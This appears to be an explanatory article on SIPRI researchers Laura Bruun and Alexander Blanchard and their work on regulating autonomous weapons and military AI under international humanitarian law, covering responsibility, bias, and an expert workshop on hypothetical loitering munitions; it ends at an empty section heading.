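# Laura Bruun and Alexander Blanchard's research at SIPRI on governing military AI

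## The two researchers, the weapons they study and the talks they address

Laura Bruun and Alexander Blanchard are senior researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where they study how law, ethics and diplomacy should deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Bruun works mainly on what the laws of war require of people who build and use autonomous weapons, and on who is responsible when an attack breaks those laws. Blanchard works mainly on the ethics of military AI, how to assess its risks, and how states might agree on rules for it. They write for diplomats and defence officials at least as much as for other scholars.

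SIPRI is an independent institute that has researched conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament since 1966. It works from open sources and publishes data, analysis and recommendations for policymakers, researchers, the press and the public. According to SIPRI's *Emerging military and security technologies*, its work on new technology aims to give policymakers evidence-based advice and bring together experts from governments, companies and different disciplines. The institute has no vote in any negotiation. It can suggest wording, convene people and publish, but states don't have to act on its work.

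Bruun has a degree in Arabic and Middle Eastern studies from the University of Copenhagen and a master's in international security and law from the University of Southern Denmark. Before joining SIPRI she worked in London for Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm from military action. According to SIPRI's biography *Laura Bruun*, her work there was to monitor and assess reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq. SIPRI still listed her as a researcher in March 2026, but by the middle of the year the profile *Laura Bruun* on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed her as a senior researcher.

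Blanchard is a political theorist with a doctorate from Queen Mary University of London. SIPRI's biography *Dr Alexander Blanchard* lists just war theory, digital ethics and the sociology of science among his subjects. He taught science and technology studies at Copenhagen, then held a digital ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fellowship was named after the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research arm. At SIPRI he works on the control of autonomy in weapons and on how organisations govern their own use of AI.

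### Weapons that strike and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Bruun (2024) adopts this working definition in *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It allows more human involvement than the word "autonomous" suggests, since someone still decides to activate the system, and someone may also watch it and be able to override it. By default, though, the system runs from activation to strike with no further human input. It applies force when its sensors and software detect a match with its target profile, which is a set of technical indicators.

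The surroundings therefore help to trigger the attack, and part of the decision to use force happens earlier. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition over ten kilometres of road. This armed drone circles until it detects something that fits its target profile, in this case a tank. The crew knows what kind of object the drone will attack, but not which tank it will strike, where or when, or what will be next to the tank. A soldier who fires an ordinary anti-tank missile at a vehicle in plain sight knows nearly all of this when pulling the trigger.

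Diplomats often use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Bruun omits "lethal" because it describes how a weapon is used and its effects, and has little to do with the weapon's design. An AWS can also injure people or damage property without killing anyone.

An AI-enabled decision support system (AI-DSS) is a computer tool that uses AI to inform military decisions, for example by suggesting targets. It does not apply force itself, so a person has to decide whether to act on its output.

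In principle, a human choice comes between the machine's output and the strike with an AI-DSS, but not necessarily with an AWS. In practice, both can play a part in the same attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare how the two affect the human role in decisions on force, how they might cause unintended harm, and which legal problems they raise. Decision support has also drawn much of the recent attention. In the October 2026 SIPRI backgrounder *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict*, Bruun and the lawyer Marta Bo point to reports that armed forces have used AI from commercial suppliers in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, but add that the number of publicly reported cases is still small.

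### The three rules of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the formal name for the laws of war, which limit whom and what a party to a conflict may attack, and how. Three of its rules recur throughout Bruun's and Blanchard's work.

Distinction requires attackers to attack only lawful targets, so a gunner may shoot at an enemy tank but not at the bus behind it. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. For example, a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper on the roof. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take feasible care to spare civilians, so a planner who can strike an ammunition store beside a market at night, when the stalls are empty, should not strike it at noon.

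All three call for judgements about particular circumstances, which AWS make difficult. The crew above the road can check before launch that the target profile fits tanks and does not fit buses. But it can only estimate how many civilians will be near the tank when the drone dives. That estimate has to cover the whole stretch of road and the whole time the drone is in the air, and it gets worse as the stretch or the flight gets longer.

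States broadly accept that AWS must comply with IHL, but they disagree about what the existing rules already forbid. A state that thinks the present law is sufficient has little reason to negotiate new rules. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), which Bruun wrote with two colleagues, aims to help governments form and express a legal view on how much existing law forbids.

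### Where states talk

The longest-running talks on AWS take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty opened for signature in 1981, and states extend it by adding protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) leads the discussion on AWS. The group can draft text and recommend it to the treaty's member states, but it cannot make law. The member states could then adopt a new protocol that would bind the countries that join it.

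Its mandate, as Bruun quotes it, was to elaborate "by consensus, possible measures". Consensus here means that no state objects, so one government can hold up all the others. This gives every military power a reason to keep taking part, but it also slows the talks. In 2023 six countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles based on IHL, while fourteen others, most of them Latin American, proposed a complete draft protocol. By 2024 support was growing for a two-tiered approach, which would prohibit some AWS and place limits and requirements on all others, but states had not agreed on the contents of either tier. They agreed to start developing rules only in November 2026.

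The General Assembly's First Committee, in New York, deals with disarmament and includes all UN member states. It can decide by vote, so a single objector cannot stop it, but its resolutions are not binding. The Assembly can use them to request reports, set up talks and show how many governments favour a course of action. It can also open negotiations on a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but such a treaty binds only the states that join, and the nuclear powers have not joined that one.

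The UN General Assembly is holding two separate discussions. One is about AWS, and it spread from Geneva to New York during 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). The other is about AI in the military domain as a whole, which includes AI-DSS. A 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on this broader subject from states, companies and others. Informal exchanges were due to begin in June 2026, according to *When algorithms go to war* (2026), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a resolution that mandates structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. The dialogues will have to start with basic questions. Blanchard and Bruun note in a joint SIPRI essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), that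 states have yet to agree what policy on military AI should achieve.

The third forum, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is a series of international summits outside the UN. It began in 2023 and has included companies, civil society and academics alongside governments from the start. States may endorse a summit's outcome document, but it has no legal force. Because states commit to less, REAIM can move faster than the talks in Geneva. Spain hosted the third summit on 4–5 February 2026, and SIPRI sent Blanchard to speak on a panel about sustaining human agency. The outcome document from that summit includes a call for states to strengthen their links with industry to turn principles of responsible use into practice.

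### The reports, the money and the methods

Bruun and Blanchard usually publish with colleagues, and often not with each other. The recurring names are Vincent Boulanin, who directs SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, Netta Goussac, a senior researcher there, Jules Palayer, a researcher, and Bo, who is an associate senior researcher at the institute. The main works, with dates and authors largely as SIPRI lists them, are these:

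- June 2021: Boulanin, Goussac and Bruun, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*
- October 2022: Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*
- March 2023: Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*
- August 2024: Bruun alone, *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*
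- June 2025: Blanchard and Bruun, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*
- August 2025: Bruun and Bo, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*
- September 2025: Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*
- 2026: Bruun and colleagues, the chapter on AI in the SIPRI Yearbook
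- October 2026: Bruun and Bo, *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict*
- November 2026: Blanchard and Bruun, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*

Bruun and Blanchard's main joint work is the June 2025 report. They also wrote the November 2026 essay together, and a February 2025 backgrounder on dilemmas in the AWS debate with Boulanin and Goussac. Bruun wrote the legal reports of 2021 to 2023 with co-authors other than Blanchard. Blanchard contributed to *Map of Practices*, a September 2025 report from AutoPractices, a project that the University of Southern Denmark runs with SIPRI to strengthen human agency and accountability in military AI. The latest pieces are more about the companies that supply the technology, and the November essay draws on a new SIPRI report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

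Governments fund much of this research. The Swedish, Dutch and Swiss foreign ministries funded Bruun's 2024 report, and the same three countries supported the 2025 comparison of AWS and AI-DSS. The German Foreign Office paid for the project on bias. According to the ICRC's profile *Alexander Blanchard*, Blanchard also worked with the UN's disarmament office on a project about the security risks of civilian technologies with military uses, funded by the Council of the European Union. These funders take part in the debates that the research is meant to inform. Bruun accepts sole responsibility for the views in her 2024 report, and nothing suggests that a ministry dictated a finding, but the choice of questions probably reflects, in part, what middle-sized European states want to know.

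Bruun and Blanchard use legal analysis, interviews and expert workshops. In their 2023 report, Bruun and colleagues used legal analysis to examine what existing IHL permits, prohibits and requires when armed forces develop and use AWS. Workshops are used for questions that legal texts do not settle. For the 2024 report, SIPRI brought 22 experts to Stockholm on 22–23 January 2024 to work through hypothetical weapons. The experts included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, as well as people from universities, civil society and the ICRC.

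That meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule makes it easier for government lawyers to discuss ideas outside their country's official position, but readers cannot tell which country's adviser held which view. Although Bruun chose the 22 participants for their range of regions, posts and expertise, they were not a representative sample of world opinion, so the workshop can bring out the reasons behind a disagreement but is poor evidence of how many states stand on each side.

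Companies now take part in these talks too. SIPRI says a workshop it held on military AI in February 2025 included representatives of OpenAI and of Palantir, an American data company that supplies armed forces. In September 2026 firms joined defence and foreign ministries, NATO and the ICRC in a closed dialogue on how to build legal requirements into the design and purchase of military AI. Bruun was the contact for the dialogue, and SIPRI plans to use the project to develop recommendations for states on norms, standards and guidance for industry. In November 2026 Blanchard and Bruun warned governments that engaging with industry can slide into undue influence over policy. Research institutes run the same risk when they invite companies to help think through the rules.

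## Human responsibility under the laws of war, and the problem of bias

The laws of war bind states and people, not machines. States in the Geneva talks agree on this, but the principle doesn't settle how much of an attack people may hand over to a machine, or who is responsible when the attack breaks the law. SIPRI's 2021 report on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) raised both questions. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) then examined who is responsible for violations. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) returned to the question of how much people may hand over to machines.

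The 2023 report draws on states' submissions to the GGE and on a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. The British foreign ministry paid for the work, and Britain is a party to some of the disagreements the report covers.

### How much a machine may do

No treaty or customary rule stops a commander from using autonomous functions to inform, support or carry out a targeting decision. The experts in Stockholm still thought there were limits to relying on these functions, for four reasons. Some rules address people directly, such as the duty to take precautions, which falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. Nobody can hold a machine accountable. Some judgements, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, depend on values and circumstances that technical indicators may not capture. Several states and the ICRC also invoke the Martens Clause, a treaty passage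 that appeals to humanity and the public conscience, though others dispute what it implies for autonomous weapon systems.

Under the rule on doubt, attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is one. Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire when its confidence drops below some threshold. Most of the experts, if not all, accepted this as an extra safeguard but not as a replacement for human judgement.

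The United States and the United Kingdom accept much heavier reliance on machines. They hold that people can make the required judgements well before the strike if the technology and the circumstances allow it. A handful of states and experts see no legal obstacle to software that computes elements of the expected military advantage or civilian loss. Someone would then have to assign a numerical weight to each of these and decide how long the weights stay valid. Other states want a human judgement reasonably close in time to the attack.

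This reflects a disagreement about whether the limits are technical or legal. Better software would remove the objection if the only problem is that today's software is bad at recognising surrender, but not if the law requires a person to judge. Bruun and colleagues ask states to specify which kind of limit they mean. This is probably the most useful request in the report, because two governments can agree on every restriction now and disagree as soon as the sensors improve.

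### What the law rules out, and what users must know

The rule against indiscriminate attacks requires attackers to aim at a "specific military objective". They must also use a weapon that they can aim at such an objective and whose effects they can limit. Some weapons fail this test by their nature, so every use of them is unlawful. Attackers can also break the rule by using an otherwise lawful weapon indiscriminately.

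Lawyers have traditionally taken a specific objective to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, but the crew of a loitering munition has identified only a type of target. Some experts would accept a class of targets, such as enemy tanks, as specific enough. Others point to the rule against treating several clearly separate targets in a town as one, which might forbid sending an autonomous weapon system after several distinct targets in one mission. The United States accepts that users may not know of the particular target at launch, as long as the weapon keeps to its target profile and a set area.

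The experts agreed about predictability only in extreme cases, such as a weapon that attacks everything that moves. A handful would also treat weapons that keep learning after deployment as indiscriminate by nature, since earlier tests may no longer reflect how the weapon behaves. A few others replied that such learning could make a weapon more reliable if armed forces test and review it first. The law sets no maximum error rate. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and conclude that the question arguably cannot be answered in the abstract.

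Most of the Stockholm experts therefore wanted more attention given to how armed forces use AWS. They worried more about attacks on bridges or public buildings, which become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, than about attacks on tanks, which are always military objectives. Several states and the ICRC want to prohibit AWS that target people, partly because the software may not recognise that a soldier has surrendered or is wounded.

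The law requires users to have some knowledge, though not certainty. According to the experts, users should know what the weapon could strike during its mission, what will influence whether and when it strikes, and how the surroundings could affect it. They should also know how and when they can intervene, what affects whether the attack is legal, and how the weapon might malfunction or misidentify a target. Several experts thought it unrealistic to expect users to know the programming in depth. Some states and experts say users must be "reasonably certain" of the effects, while others ask only for a good-faith assessment of the available information, which a commander could easily make without being reasonably certain.

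Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Some states conclude from this that a person must be involved in real time. Germany considers this unnecessary if users have sufficient assurance of how the weapon will behave, and adds that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself.

Experts and states disagree about what counts as an "attack." Some experts said that every shot is an attack, while the United States holds that one firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack. Each attack needs a new legal assessment, so a drone that strikes three vehicles in an hour might need three assessments or only one, depending on the definition. Bruun and colleagues recommended that states work through such cases with concrete scenarios, as Bruun did with the experts she convened in 2024.

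### Who answers for a strike on a lorry

Suppose an army sends an AWS to hunt tanks, and it hits a civilian lorry carrying an excavator and kills the driver. An engineer at a private company had trained the recognition software on very few pictures of such loads. A commander had approved the mission based on tests in open desert, although the lorry was on a road through farmland. An operator, who had a video link and an abort button, had launched the weapon and then turned to another task.

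A state is responsible when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Fault and damage matter only if the particular obligation requires them.

In this case, attributing conduct to the state is the easier half. The commander and the operator act for the state because they belong to its armed forces. The engineer's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the work, or later adopted it as its own. Otherwise, the state may still be responsible for its own failures, such as an inadequate legal review of the weapon. But the duty to review weapons comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined.

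The breach is harder to establish. The law forbids making civilians the object of attack, but some lawyers take this to cover only deliberate attacks, and the crew meant to hit a tank. A reckless attack might still count as indiscriminate, and relying on desert tests for a mission over farmland might breach the duty to take precautions. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapon systems and the resulting harm, even when a malfunction is the cause.

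The two positions may differ less than they seem to. Bruun and colleagues found that states and experts seem to agree that an unintended incident is not a violation when nobody intended or foresaw the failure and the attacker had taken enough care. The case of the lorry then depends on how much care is enough, and the law is vague about that.

To hold an individual criminally responsible, a court must find that the same person carried out the prohibited conduct and had the required state of mind. Bo and colleagues write that a person who develops or uses an autonomous weapon system (AWS) could commit a war crime by intending an attack on protected people or objects, or by knowing that the weapon will cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, people know of a consequence if they are aware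 that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness that it might occur is generally not enough.

The engineer, the commander and the operator would probably all escape conviction on these facts. The commander is the most exposed, because lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can be enough to convict. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it can in 2003, when it convicted the general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. A commander who knew that the tests left out farmland and went ahead anyway would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard.

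Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But an operator who merely neglects a screen has probably not committed a war crime, so this rule is of little use here. A prosecutor would have a much better case if the operator recognised the lorry and let the weapon continue.

Three careless choices can therefore make the state responsible without making anyone a war criminal. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also accepts that some military AI creates conceptual obstacles to holding individuals responsible. But this problem is not unique to AI, since a gunner who carelessly shells the wrong house may not be a war criminal either. Bo and colleagues mostly find that AWS worsen old disputes. They do not cover domestic administrative penalties or corporate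 liability, which might apply to the engineer's company when war crimes law does not.

### The case for traceability

Bo and colleagues use "tracing back" to mean discerning a violation, scrutinising it and attributing it to someone. An investigator of the lorry strike would need to know whether the software, the choice of road or the unwatched screen was to blame. The software may be too opaque for the investigator to learn why it made a mistake, and different people make the relevant decisions at different times. But digital logs could record what the sensors detected and which commands the operator gave, which may be better evidence than a gunner's memory. Bo and colleagues say the practical effect of AWS on investigations is not well understood.

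States must already investigate alleged grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and prosecute or extradite the suspects. Requiring them to build weapons in a way that makes investigation possible goes further. A government that shares the American view of accidents could reply that the law requires it to take care before an attack but leaves record-keeping to its discretion. But without records, nobody can tell a genuine malfunction from negligence, so states could call any bad strike an accident. This is a strong argument for requiring traceability in new rules, but a weaker one for saying that existing law already requires it.

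The 2022 report recommends that states first clarify who must do what, when and where in developing and using AWS. It also recommends that they share how they review weapons, train their forces and investigate incidents, and that they identify technical features that make violations hard to trace. Identifying these features could help states decide which AWS to prohibit and which to regulate.

### Bias as a failure of care

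The software in the example failed because its training data included too few lorries with unusual loads. Data can have similar gaps for people of a particular gender or ethnicity, or for people with disabilities. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, define bias as systematically skewed performance that leads a military AI system to behave differently, without justification, depending on such social characteristics. Some engineers use the word more neutrally and would say that a system good at finding one type of tank has a useful bias towards that tank. Blanchard and Bruun chose the narrower meaning because states say they are worried about unfair treatment.

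Bruun and Blanchard trace bias to three sources. The first is society. If security forces have watched one district more closely than others, they will have found more militants there, and even an accurate record of past targets will steer the software back to that district. The second is developers' choices, especially when they use a proxy for something they cannot measure, such as age or gender for combatant status. The third is use. A threat-detection tool trained on rural data may do badly in a city, and a system that learns from feedback may pick up its user's prejudices.

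Bruun and Bo's 2025 report for SIPRI makes a legal argument about bias, using hypothetical cases that 15 experts discussed in Stockholm. For example, a system's developers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although, as Bruun and Bo point out on the ICRC's law blog, migrant workers may also use them heavily. The system could then mark civilians as targets, which threatens distinction. Another system might estimate the number of civilians in an area from phone activity and miss people who have no phone. A commander who relied on it would underestimate the expected civilian harm, which threatens proportionality.

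But neither mistake is automatically a violation. The law gives armed forces considerable discretion over target profiles, though that discretion may not cover an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker could reasonably expect, not the harm that results. Both rules therefore depend on whether someone should have foreseen the bias.

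The principle of precautions is a better fit, because a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough for a violation, without any intent to cause harm. It also includes a duty of constant care to spare civilians, which applies throughout military operations and not just during an attack. Bruun and Bo say this duty arguably extends to the choice of training data, so relying only on Western media could fall short. Some errors are easy to foresee. For example, a system that relies on pre-war data is likely to undercount people with disabilities, who, according to the report, make up around 16 per cent of a population in peacetime but up to 30 per cent during conflict.

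This is the most persuasive part of their work on bias, but it has two weak points. The experts at the 2022 workshop generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack does not, on its face, cover a weapon's development, and only some thought the duty of constant care covers design. Failing to take precautions is also not in itself a war crime, as Bo and colleagues note, so although the argument can make states responsible for biased systems, it is of little use to prosecutors.

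The laws of war ban "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits. This ban might help guard against bias in military AI. It clearly protects prisoners and others under a warring party's control, but states have not settled whether it applies to targeting.

Bruun and Bo do not think anyone can remove bias entirely. They want training data that represents the place where the system will operate, though collecting it may mean more surveillance of the people there. Most of the experts they consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapon systems out of populated areas and limit them to targets that are military by nature. For AI decision support systems, the main safeguard is time to check the output against other sources. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, makes this check less reliable.

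### Acheson's objection

SIPRI and Germany presented the work at a UN side event in New York on 27 October 2025. Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, spoke at the event. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) called the SIPRI report helpful but argued that bias may be deliberate, because states could program systems to target people with certain identities. Acheson also argued that the largest AI producers were rejecting attempts to reduce bias, and cited press reports about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said that the human check took about 20 seconds, and it reportedly amounted to confirming that the target was male. Acheson concluded that states should work to keep AI out of military systems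 altogether.

Bruun and Bo can answer part of this. Deliberately targeting civilians because of their identity is the easier legal case, since it violates the principle of distinction and involves the intent that a war crime requires. They also say that crude proxies for combatant status are unlikely to be sufficient on their own, which counts against treating every man as a militant. But the 2025 report limits bias to *unintentional* skew. The 2024 definition, which had no such limit, would have been better to keep, because a planner may deliberately choose a discriminatory criterion and sincerely believe it is lawful.

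Bruun and Bo have less of an answer to the proposal to keep AI out of military use. Their legal analysis can identify uses that break the rules, but it cannot show that the remaining uses are worth having. Human planners are biased too, as they point out, so attacks with AI should be compared with attacks without it. Acheson says there is no evidence so far that military AI brings benefits, and Bruun and Bo offer none. But Acheson does not show that human planners would do less harm.

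### What companies know and armies need

Many of the proposed measures depend on private companies. According to the SIPRI report, many military AI systems build on foundation models, large general-purpose models that private developers train. Those developers may not know where an army will use the resulting system, let alone how people there signal surrender or which of them own phones.

The army knows more about the place but may know little about the training data. The experts wanted operators to learn what the data represented, how developers labelled it and how the system performed in tests. Trade secrecy makes this difficult. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many governments would insist on it. Even access may not be enough, since some technical experts think nobody can adequately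 audit machine-learning systems.

Governments have the most leverage before they buy a system. Bruun and Bo want them to include specialists in bias in procurement teams and to check for bias during the legal review of a weapon. In the lorry example, the army would have asked the company which vehicles the software had been trained on, and tested it on farmland before the commander had to decide. A system that keeps learning after delivery would probably need repeated reviews, so the army would need the company's cooperation long after the sale.

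## Human agency, tested on hypothetical weapons and on AI advice

An army that tests a weapon on farmland still has to know which results should rule out buying it. The two-tiered approach would give states a common answer, but they have proposed several ways to divide the tiers. One proposal would put rules on development in the first tier and rules on use in the second. Another would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and restrict "partially" autonomous ones. Bruun keeps the usual split between prohibitions and restrictions, and reserves the first tier for types and uses of autonomous weapon systems that would be unlawful in all circumstances.

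Setting limits in either tier is hard because almost all of them depend on context. An hour-long flight may be harmless over empty desert but reckless over a town, so a government asked for a maximum flight time can always reply that it depends. Bruun therefore fixed the context first and then asked experts what limits they wanted.

### Two invented weapons

Twenty-two experts met in Stockholm in January 2024 and assessed two hypothetical loitering munitions. Most were lawyers specializing in international humanitarian law, and one, Netta Goussac, had written earlier SIPRI reports with Bruun. In the first round on each weapon, the experts reviewed its design and intended use and said whether anything should be off-limits. In the second, Bruun described a particular battle and asked the experts what control measures they would need, such as an exclusion zone or a limit on flight time. She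 published her report on the meeting that August.

Alpha-100 hunts tanks and other armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours. It compares their shape, heat and height with hard-coded rules. It recognises targets with 85 per cent accuracy in clear weather on open ground, but only 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings, and it cannot recognise people. It is used mainly where communications are down, so nobody can call it back.

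One variant raises accuracy to 95 per cent by using machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It also switches itself off if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of a potential target. Another variant can attack civilian pick-up trucks that carry gun turrets.

Beta-100 is smaller and attacks people in trenches for up to 20 minutes. It targets anyone visibly armed and in uniform, and holds fire if it detects arms raised above the head. One variant uses facial recognition to find senior officers in cities. Another targets civilians who have joined the fighting, and infers their intentions from whether they carry a weapon and from signs such as posture and facial expression.

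| Weapon and target | Accuracy | Surroundings | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100: tanks, hard-coded rules | 85% | No civilians | Most accepted it |
| Alpha variant: tanks, machine learning | 95% | Civilians possible | About half rejected any machine learning |
| Alpha variant: pick-ups with turrets | 88% | Civilians possible | More than half rejected it |
| Beta-100: combatants in trenches | 85% | No civilians seen | Evenly split |
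| Beta variant: civilians taking part in hostilities | 85% | Hard or dangerous to enter | All rejected it |

### Where the experts drew lines

Most of the experts accepted the tank hunter in an area without civilians because a tank that is a lawful target at launch will probably still be lawful to attack two hours later. Some would have limited it to targets that are large, stationary and militarily important.

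A pick-up truck is a lawful target only while someone uses it for military purposes, and its status can change while the weapon is in the air. More than half of the experts therefore said nobody should design or use AWS to attack such objects. The others wanted to consider where the truck was, how much its destruction would matter, and what the army would use instead. If the alternative is a larger bomb, a ban could increase the harm to civilians. The United States has used a similar argument against banning AWS from populated areas.

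The experts split evenly over using Beta-100 against soldiers in trenches. Opponents thought it was too likely to kill someone who was wounded or surrendering, since the signs of either vary so much with context. Supporters replied that the law requires the user to judge this, and that existing practice allows some delay between the judgement and the strike. But a shell is usually in the air for about a minute, while Beta-100 can stay in the air for 20 minutes, so their argument depends on how much delay is too much. Several experts who saw no firm legal basis for a ban still said they would not use such a weapon, for ethical or political reasons.

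Everyone rejected the weapon that targets civilians who take part in hostilities. Even people struggle to judge in real time whether a civilian is taking part, and many experts doubted that engineers could turn that judgement into data. A few said they might reconsider if the weapon reacted only to actions such as firing a gun.

Many experts thought 85 per cent accuracy was too low for any use, while others wanted to know how the weapon would fail. A drone that misses a tank and crashes into sand is much less worrying than one that mistakes a bus for a tank. The group agreed only that accuracy of 50 per cent or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate everywhere.

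A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these failures. Suppose a weapon correctly classifies 95 per cent of tanks and 95 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a road with 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it would mark nine or ten tanks as targets, along with about ten civilian vehicles. In a desert with only 10 tanks, it would mark no civilian vehicles. A treaty that set a minimum accuracy would therefore achieve little without limits on where armies could use the weapon.

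About half of the experts rejected machine learning for target recognition even when it improved accuracy, because users may not understand the software well enough to anticipate what it will do. The rest thought tight limits on area and time could compensate. But most agreed to rule out weapons that keep learning after activation, since these could change their targeting criteria without the users' knowledge. This was the closest the group came to agreeing on a ban. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, support banning such weapons because of the testing problem that some experts had raised at the 2022 workshop.

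### From combinations to human agency

The experts often objected to a combination of features more than to any one of them. Bruun sorts the sources of unpredictability into the system, the target and the environment. Most experts found a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, once it had more than one unpredictable element. A user who cannot be sure that a truck will remain a military target can compensate by choosing an area without civilians. But if the software and the traffic are also unpredictable, the user has little reason to think a judgement made at launch will still hold an hour later.

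Existing law contains rules of this kind. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits using air-delivered incendiaries against military targets inside a concentration of civilians, but it does not ban the weapons themselves or all attacks on those targets.

Counting unpredictable elements is a reasonable place to start, but the exercise is weak evidence for it as a rule because the scenarios changed several things at once. For example, the variant that introduced machine learning also moved the weapon from an empty combat zone to countryside between two villages. A count also treats every kind of uncertainty as equally serious, when one element can be enough for experts to reject a use. Almost all of them would have rejected the attack on civilians in any surroundings.

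Bruun found that most of the assessments share the premise that targeting decisions are for people to make. Users must therefore be able to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. Bruun calls this ability human agency and proposes it as the basis for both tiers. Tier 1 would ban AWS whose design or use undermines it in all circumstances, and tier 2 would specify what users must know and do to preserve it.

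The experts agreed more easily on the contents of tier 2. As at the 2022 workshop, they wanted users to understand the weapon and its surroundings, including how often it fails and how civilians move in and around the target area. They also wanted states to make clear who is responsible for what, as in the 2022 report. Bruun counts programmers and the people who label training data among the "users".

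This agreement is narrower than it sounds, because the experts were as divided as states over whether someone must be able to intervene in real time. Both sides can endorse human agency and still disagree about Alpha-100 when its communications are jammed, since the word "reasonably" doesn't settle the question. But a human agency requirement has an advantage over a list of banned technologies, because a government would have to explain how its users could predict and control a particular weapon, and that demand would still make sense when the sensors improved.

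Bruun acknowledges that governments with more staff can prepare better, and that discussing restrictions on a weapon may make it seem acceptable to people who would otherwise oppose it. She also notes that, with so many IHL lawyers present, participants often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them. She recommends using scenarios alongside other methods. The results are also imprecise, since "more than half" of 22 people could mean only 12.

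### Lessons from earlier treaties

In an essay for the ICRC's law blog, Bruun draws three lessons from past arms control. The first is that states can agree on a prohibition without defining a class of weapons. India wants a definition of AWS before negotiating rules, while Pakistan and Palestine think states can do without one, partly because armies can add autonomy to existing weapons. Past treaties have banned or restricted weapons by their physical features, functions, effects or uses. For AWS, Bruun suggests looking at functions and banning those that deprive users of the necessary control over targeting decisions.

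The Geneva expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* AWS in 2026, according to Lundgren and Wood. They consider it far too broad because it covers weapons that can kill people even if their designers meant them only for objects. An air-defence missile might count because its debris can kill people on the ground. With a definition this broad, states still have to do nearly all the work of deciding what to prohibit.

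Bruun's second lesson is that restrictions can spell out what general legal duties mean for a particular weapon. The CCW's protocol on mines, for example, requires parties to mark, fence and clear mined areas. States could do the same for AWS by specifying what "feasible precautions" require.

The third lesson is that treaties can address concerns beyond IHL if states want them to. States restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered them inhumane. But Bruun adds that perceived military usefulness has probably shaped past agreements most. The CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons that armed forces did not want, and states had to leave consensus-based forums to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This is discouraging for efforts to regulate AWS, because many armed forces want them. Military usefulness may also help explain why learning after activation was the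 easiest thing to reject, since most known military systems stop learning before deployment and armed forces would give up little.

AWS also differ from earlier subjects of arms control because they have no characteristic effect, such as blindness or burns, that states could prohibit. Bruun suggests that states may have to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether to regulate how people make decisions instead of a specific technology. If they regulate decision-making, they have no obvious reason to limit the rules to weapons, since software that only gives advice can also change how people decide.

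### When the machine only advises

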